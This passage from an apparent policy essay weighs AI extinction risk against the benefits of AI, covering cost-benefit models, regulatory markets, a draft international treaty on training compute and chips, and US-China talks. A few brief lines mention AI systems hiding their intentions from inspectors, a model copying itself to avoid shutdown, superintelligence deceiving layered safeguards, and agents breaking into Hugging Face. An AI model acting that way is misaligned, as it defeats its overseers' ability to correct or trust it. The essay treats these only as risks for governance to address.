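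1. A catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion or fewer people, so the package would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Among 330 million Americans, that would save about 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.

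About $517 billion of this would go to Americans alive today, so the package would be worthwhile even if we ignored the benefits to future people and foreigners.

The 0.1-point reduction is the most important step, and it is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine 1,000 worlds like this one and consider whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. Only about $10 billion of the money would go to AI, for research on safety and governance. By their method, that spending would be worth its cost if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000.

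They avoid arguing from the enormous value of future generations, a view known as longtermism. They think a government that acted fully on this view would have to impose extreme sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not tolerate. One example they give is very cautious regulation of technology, which could deprive people of cures. Their argument therefore gives good support to safety research and cheap rules for frontier developers, but much less to a ban that might cost trillions of dollars, unless the ban would reduce the risk by far more than 0.1 percentage points.

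### Adopting slowly while learning

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modelled the speed of technology adoption in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), assuming that society learns about a technology's dangers over time. According to Jones's summary, they found that delaying adoption of a technology with large costs and benefits can be best if the costs are irreversible.

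Adopting a risky technology slowly can be better than adopting it everywhere at once. Suppose a technology is worth 10 a year in each of ten industries, but there is a 10% chance that it is harmful. If it is, it does irreversible damage of 200 in each industry that uses it, and after a year everyone learns this and stops using it. Using it in all ten industries from the start brings a benefit of 100 in the first year and expected damage of 200, a net loss of 100. Trying it in one industry brings a benefit of 10 and expected damage of 20, a net loss of 10. The one-industry trial gives society the same information after a year, and the other industries can then adopt the technology if it is safe.

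This is a good argument for introducing ordinary AI systems gradually, for example in offices before hospitals. It works less well for extinction, because a superintelligence in one company could kill people in all ten industries. Trying it in one place would then bring a benefit of 10 and the full expected damage of 200, which is worse than using it everywhere. To benefit from going slowly, people would have to use weaker systems or secure tests to learn about the danger before anyone built a system that could kill everyone.

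### From a threshold to a law

A threshold such as 33% or 97% is the highest risk at which building superintelligence is still better than never having it. It isn't a reason to accept that risk when a small sacrifice would lower it. Someone who would accept a 33% risk rather than go without superintelligence should still support a rule that delayed the launch by a year and cut the risk from 10% to 5%. The reduction would save about 400 million lives on average, while the delay would lead to at most 62 million deaths. Even very optimistic assumptions about the benefits are therefore compatible with safety rules and temporary pauses, if those measures work.

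A permanent ban is harder to justify than a temporary one because it gives up the benefits forever. Its supporters have to show either that the risk would stay above the acceptable level however long researchers worked to reduce it, or that future generations matter so much that almost no risk is acceptable. Supporters of a ban that ends when researchers can control the system don't have to show either, but the ban still has to reduce the risk enough to make up for the deaths during the wait.

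| Model | Main assumptions | Acceptable risk of extinction | What it implies for regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, spending on safety | Companies will develop AI; a life is worth $10 million | Not calculated | Large spending on safety if it works; no conclusion about a ban |
| Jones, growth with log utility | AI raises growth to 10%; every doubling of consumption is equally good | About 33% | A permanent ban only if the risk is very high |
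| Jones, growth with greater risk aversion | The same growth, but extra wealth soon adds little | 2% or less | Stop if the risk is 3% or more |
| Jones, with longer lives | Greater risk aversion, and AI halves mortality | About 25% | Continue at 3%, but take cheap precautions |
| Bostrom, now or never | Only living people count; success brings 1,400 years of life | 97%, or 44% with a 3% discount rate | No permanent ban except at extreme risk |
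| Bostrom, with safety progress | Research removes a tenth of the risk each year | 19% at launch, or about 6% with actual death rates | Delay until the risk falls to that level |
| Bostrom, with future people added | Humanity would last another 14,000 years at its present size | About 9%, or 52% if AI doubles that time | Depends on whether AI prevents other disasters |
| Shulman and Thornley | Prevention costs $400 billion and lowers the risk by 0.1 points | Not calculated | Fund safety research and other cheap protection |
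| Acemoglu and Lensman | Damage is irreversible and society learns over time | Not calculated | Adopt gradually, if early use can't cause the whole disaster |

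## Whether rules on development would reduce the risk

A person can believe that developers put strangers at serious risk, and that the benefits don't excuse it, and still oppose rules on development because they expect the rules to fail. An externality is evidence that an unregulated market does worse than an ideal government would, but real governments make mistakes too. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised what he called the "nirvana" approach of comparing a real market with an imaginary perfect regulator.

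Suppose unregulated development carries a 5% chance of extinction. A good rule would lower this to 3%, and a bad one would raise it to 6% by driving the work to less careful developers. If legislators are equally likely to write either rule, the average risk is 4.5%, so passing a rule still helps. If the chance of a good rule is below one in three, passing a rule increases the risk. Critics therefore need to show only that bad rules are likely enough, or harmful enough, to outweigh the benefit of good ones.

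### Regulators who know less than developers

Regulators know less about frontier models than the companies that build them do. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma, in which a government at first knows too little about a technology to regulate it well, and by the time it has learned enough, the technology is hard to control.

They study a remedy called a regulatory market, in which the government sets targets and licenses private regulators to check whether companies meet them. The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors are a similar idea. In the model, companies see how good their regulator is before they decide whether to be careful. In a simplified version, two companies compete for a market worth 100. If both are careful, each spends 5 on safety and has an even chance of winning, so each expects 45. A company that cuts corners against a careful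 rival is sure to win, but it has a 20% chance of a disaster that destroys the prize, so it expects 80. If the regulator catches and stops half of all corner-cutters, that 80 falls to 40, and being careful pays better. Being careful would still pay better at a detection rate of 44%.

A regulator can deter carelessness without catching every offender, but only if it has an incentive to be good at detecting unsafe behavior. If the government pays it for each offender it catches, a good regulator earns nothing once companies behave safely for fear of being caught. It then stops investing in better tests, and the companies become careless again. Bova and colleagues instead propose paying regulators by default and withholding payment only when they miss unsafe behavior they should have found.

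If regulators missed that a company had skipped its safety tests, a government inspector could discover it later from the company's records. But the inspector might not be able to tell from those records that an AI system had hidden its intentions.

### Rules that freeze and rules that distract

Laws also go out of date. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a system whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, legislators would have had to pass another one to lower the threshold.

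The usual answer to the problem of outdated rules is to let an agency define which models the law covers, since it can revise a definition faster than a legislature can. Winter and Bullock also suggest conditional rules, which take effect only if a specified event occurs. They admit that agencies answer to voters less directly than legislators do. A libertarian who dislikes outdated rules may not think giving officials more discretion is an improvement.

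Even an up-to-date rule can take safety staff away from more important work. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* argues this through invented stories. In one, a safety engineer suspects that a new model has unexplored dangerous abilities. Her manager tells her to drop the matter and fix the model's trouble recognising people with facial tattoos, because the regulator won't approve the model otherwise. In another, researchers want computing power for a harmless study of how models work inside. The regulator turns them down but approves huge requests from defence contractors, whose applications fit its forms.

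The stories are illustrations rather than evidence, but anyone who has dealt with a large bureaucracy will find them plausible. They leave out what the engineer would do without the law. Her manager might have put her on a feature that customers would pay for, since customers pay little for protection against catastrophe. Legislators can also leave the engineer free to investigate by letting companies choose their own precautions and having an outsider judge whether the precautions are adequate. But legislators would again have to find an outsider who knows enough to judge.

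The objection is much weaker against reporting requirements. According to Winter and Bullock, a rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months. Complying would have taken almost no one away from safety research.

### Work that moves somewhere else

In another of the invented stories, the American public is frightened and Congress shuts down the AI companies. Researchers move to India and Australia, while China keeps developing AI. Within four years AI is as advanced as before, but the people building it care less about safety.

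Some supporters of a ban largely agree with this prediction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They think that if both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues work at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and like him they conclude that the rules have to apply everywhere.

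Whether governments can enforce rules on AI development depends on how easily a developer can hide. A chemist can make a nerve agent in a small laboratory, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that frontier training needs chips and electricity that are hard to hide. The chips also come from a concentrated supply chain, so governments could watch a few factories and data centres instead of every programmer. They could search for existing chips through sales records, power use, inspections, whistleblowers and spying. A researcher who moved to another country would still need the chips.

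### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues have written a full treaty text based on this argument. A council led by the United States and China would govern the treaty, and other powers could join the council later. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would start at a tenth of the threshold in Sanders and Casar's bill and a hundredth of the one in California's law. Companies had already released several models above the treaty's limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another above the limit.

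Outside monitored sites, nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, in one place. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10^15 operations a second, 16 chips would take about two years to reach the banned level of computation but only a week to reach the monitored level. The limit would therefore make large secret runs very slow, but it would do much less to prevent medium-sized runs without approval.

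The United States and China don't trust each other, so each could verify the other's compliance independently. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips, to check whether a data centre was training a new model or only running an existing one. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of this checking. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions and export controls, and member countries would disrupt their development of superintelligence if necessary.

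Scher and colleagues propose building up to the full agreement in stages, because the political will for it doesn't yet exist. They acknowledge several drawbacks: some useful AI would never be built, the United States would lose its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, investors would lose money, and there would be some added risk of authoritarian rule. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable.

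### The chip rules in Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that published a gloomy forecast called *AI 2027* in 2025, released a less drastic proposal, *AI 2040*. It describes how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A and says it is a recommendation, not a prediction.

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending the plan, lists its chip rules. Factories that make AI chips, companies that buy them and data centres that house them would have to register and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres would need strong protection against hackers, and those that train models would have to publish basic facts such as the size of each training run and prove that they were running the code they claimed. Eventually, software on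 the chips would let either the United States or China stop them at any time. Governments could use cruder switches until that software existed.

| | Draft agreement (2025) | Plan A (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Halt progress towards superintelligence until it is safe, perhaps for decades | Delay superintelligence until 2040 |
| Training | A ban above 10^24 operations | A ceiling on capabilities that rises gradually |
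| Chips | At most 16 H100s or the equivalent outside monitored sites | Registration, inspection and a way to halt the chips |
| New algorithms | Restrictions on research that leads towards superintelligence | A duty to publish the research behind each model |

Critics called these rules Orwellian. The essay replies that the United States already regulates addictive medicines in much the same way: factories and pharmacies register, accept inspections and keep records, and most people hardly notice. It adds that there was little protest in January 2026 when the Trump administration required chipmakers to check the identity of certain customers and of those customers' customers.

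The comparison with drug regulation is fair for registration and inspection, which would mainly burden a small industry. It is much less reassuring about the power to halt chips, because no drug law lets a foreign government close every American pharmacy at once. A hospital or bank that relied on AI would depend on both the Chinese and American governments not to use that power.

### Laptops and better algorithms

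Ordinary phones and computers also contain chips, and nobody proposes to inspect them all. But no government could secretly link enough of them to train a frontier model. Plan A estimates that this would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run spread across different places has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialized AI chips.

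The estimate will go out of date as people buy more and better devices. Once the total computing power of new consumer devices was on course to double, the plan would call for limiting sales through tradable permits or redesigning ordinary chips so that they couldn't train AI. At current growth rates, the doubling would come in the mid-2030s, several years before the plan ends. Nobody would need a licence for a laptop, but the rules would eventually affect people who had nothing to do with AI.

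Better algorithms are a more serious problem, because they let developers do more with the same chips. Suppose a dangerous system needs 10^26 operations today. If researchers halve that requirement every year, it will fall below the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 in less than seven years, or in just over four if they cut it to a third every year. A limit on operations is therefore not enough on its own for a treaty meant to last for decades.

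Scher and colleagues recognise this, so their treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms and into ways of defeating the inspections. It would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. These research restrictions would be much harder to enforce than the limits on chips, because ideas can't be detected through electricity use as data centres can.

Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach and makes companies publish their methods, so that no company can get far ahead. The published methods would also help anyone with a hidden stock of chips, so the plan works only if inspectors find nearly all of them. Under the draft agreement, inspectors can miss more chips if the agreement succeeds in slowing research.

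### Who would hold the power

Rules on who may train powerful AI also affect who may have it. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes a hypothetical licensing law that eliminates freely available models. Everyone then has to buy from a few giant companies, which eventually produce most of the country's output. A state could also keep the best systems for itself and use them to watch its citizens.

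Defenders of Plan A reply that an unregulated race also concentrates power. If one company reaches superintelligence first, that company or its government might dominate everyone else, even without a licensing law. Under the plan, many companies would work under the same limit, and other countries would receive computing power in return for joining. The group expects that by 2035, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power.

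That would be a better outcome than a single winner, but it requires governments to carry out the whole plan. Plan A would also stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, because anyone can download such models and nobody can then recall them or keep their safeguards in place. The essay defending the plan concedes that a less idealistic government might ban open models without ever making companies publish their algorithms. Someone who fears governments more than machines could reasonably reject the plan for that reason, but they would still need a way to deal with the power of whoever wins the race.

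### The China argument

The most common objection to American rules is that China would not follow them. A simple table can show when this objection is right. Suppose each country can race or hold back. Leading in AI is worth 100, trailing is worth 0, and each country gets 50 if neither leads. If both race, each has an even chance of leading. A catastrophe subtracts 500 from each country's total, and its probability is 20% if at least one country races and 2% if both hold back.

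| America's payoff, then China's | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 39, 39 | −100, −20 |
| **United States races** | −20, −100 | −60, −60 |

The United States is better off racing if China races, because −60 is better than −100, and holding back if China holds back, because 39 is better than −20. Each country therefore wants to race only if it expects the other to, like the companies in the earlier models of competition.

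What American restraint achieves by itself depends on how China responds and on how dangerous a race with one runner would be.

| Situation | America races | America holds back | Effect of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| China was not going to race | −20 | 39 | Helps |
| China races alone but less hurriedly, with a 10% risk | −60 | −50 | Helps a little |
| China races alone with a 12% risk | −60 | −60 | None |
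| China races alone with a 20% risk | −60 | −100 | Harms |
| Nobody can control superintelligence, so any race ends in catastrophe | −500 | −500 | None, beyond some delay |

The objection is therefore right in the fourth case, where China remains as reckless as before and takes the lead. Even then, with these figures, the United States should hold back if it sees at least a 29% chance that doing so would persuade China to stop. Yudkowsky's view corresponds to the last case, which is why he wants a treaty and puts little faith in a national ban.

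The values in the table also depend on how dangerous each government thinks AI is. If a government puts the risk at 2% whatever anybody does, it values racing alone at 88 and mutual restraint at only 39, so it would break an agreement if it could get away with it. Inspectors would have to stop it, because it wouldn't fear catastrophe enough to restrain itself.

All of this assumes that rules slow a country's AI development. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that well-designed rules often don't, and that leads in AI disappear too quickly to be worth sacrificing safety for. He cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If leads are that short, the United States gains little by deregulating, but it would also gain little time by pausing alone. The evidence that rules needn't slow innovation comes largely from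 environmental law, so it is only suggestive for AI. It is easy to believe that requiring incident reports wouldn't slow innovation, but very hard to believe that of a ban on large training runs.

Racing first and negotiating later has its own risks. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* warns that China might respond to an American bid for dominance by escalating, possibly to the point of war. A later agreement would also be harder to verify, because each country would have spent years making chips that the other had not counted.

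### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The U.S. and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk about AI. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that they had just held a dialogue, as Xi Jinping visited Washington. The next day the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council confirmed both but called the technology AI.

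An incident channel could be useful if an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers and Beijing mistook the accident for an attack. But Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. The FRONTIER Act's reporting duties would provide part of the domestic system in the United States if Congress passed the act. In the same article, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that the September results might be about as much as the US-China relationship allows.

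Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this. China's account said only that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's account mentioned no limits on military systems, and that Xi had agreed with President Biden in 2024 to keep decisions to use nuclear weapons in human hands. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance with the new understanding.

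Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump said he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails" and both wanted moderate regulations. In the same press conference, Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent insisted that the United States had to stay ahead.

By late November, the talks had produced plans for an incident channel and an unwritten understanding about how armies use AI. Neither limits what companies may train. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and on renting computing power to Chinese customers abroad. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying that China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was many years behind. If China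 succeeds, a future treaty would have to provide for inspecting its chip factories.

### Preparing to regulate

People who doubt that governments can write good AI rules now may still want them to be able to do so later. Winter and Bullock call their version of this idea "radical optionality". They think that within ten years AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but that nobody knows what form the change will take. They therefore argue that governments should avoid heavy restrictions for now and spend almost without limit on learning how to regulate.

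They would start with the reporting and transparency duties already in several laws, then add independent audits. They would protect any employee of a frontier developer who tells the government about a serious danger, even if nobody has broken the law, whereas California's SB 53 protects only some of the staff who work on catastrophic risks. They would also pay for more government testing of models, help agencies share secret information, and reassure companies that they can discuss safety with each other without breaking antitrust law.

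The best argument for preparing early is that expertise takes years to build. Suppose a government needs three years to hire specialists and set up secure testing, and clear evidence of danger arrives one year before the danger. If the government waits for that evidence before preparing, it will be ready two years too late. Preparing early costs taxpayers money but places few restrictions on companies.

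Winter and Bullock oppose a treaty against frontier development, partly because new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. That record is weak evidence about extinction, since no surviving society could have recorded a technology that killed everyone. Their strategy also depends on a warning arriving in time and on officials being willing to act on it. A conditional rule would help with the second requirement. For example, Congress could decide now that licensing will begin if an independent test finds that a model can copy itself and avoid being shut down. Winter and Bullock would address the libertarian worry about emergency powers by limiting what agencies may do and having Congress and the White House oversee them.

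Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and then joined the Foundation for American Innovation, is more wary of committing to any one path. In September 2025 he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he saw an 80–90% chance of superintelligence within 20 years, but he thought most proposals for regulating it were premature because "regulation invites path dependency". For instance, a law written to stop rogue AI might suppress open models and leave a few companies with too much power, which he considered a bigger danger than rogue AI.

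Ball prefers measures that would be worth having in almost any future. Better control over what a model says could protect a suicidal teenager and prevent someone from getting help with a biological weapon. He also supports requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders. He admits that if they check only sequences longer than 50 units, a criminal could order pieces of 49 and join them. But intelligence agencies and disease monitoring might catch what the screening missed. If each of three such layers stops 80% of the attempts that reach it, fewer than 1% get through all three (0.2³ = 0.008).

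The three layers work well against criminals, whose tricks for getting past one layer seldom help with the next. But a superintelligence that could deceive one set of guards might deceive them all, and three layers would then protect little better than one. Ball thought rogue AI was not the main concern, so he had less reason to plan for that case. He gave the interview ten months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and he does change his mind about particular rules. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported SB 53 a year later, after the abilities of newer "reasoning" models impressed him.
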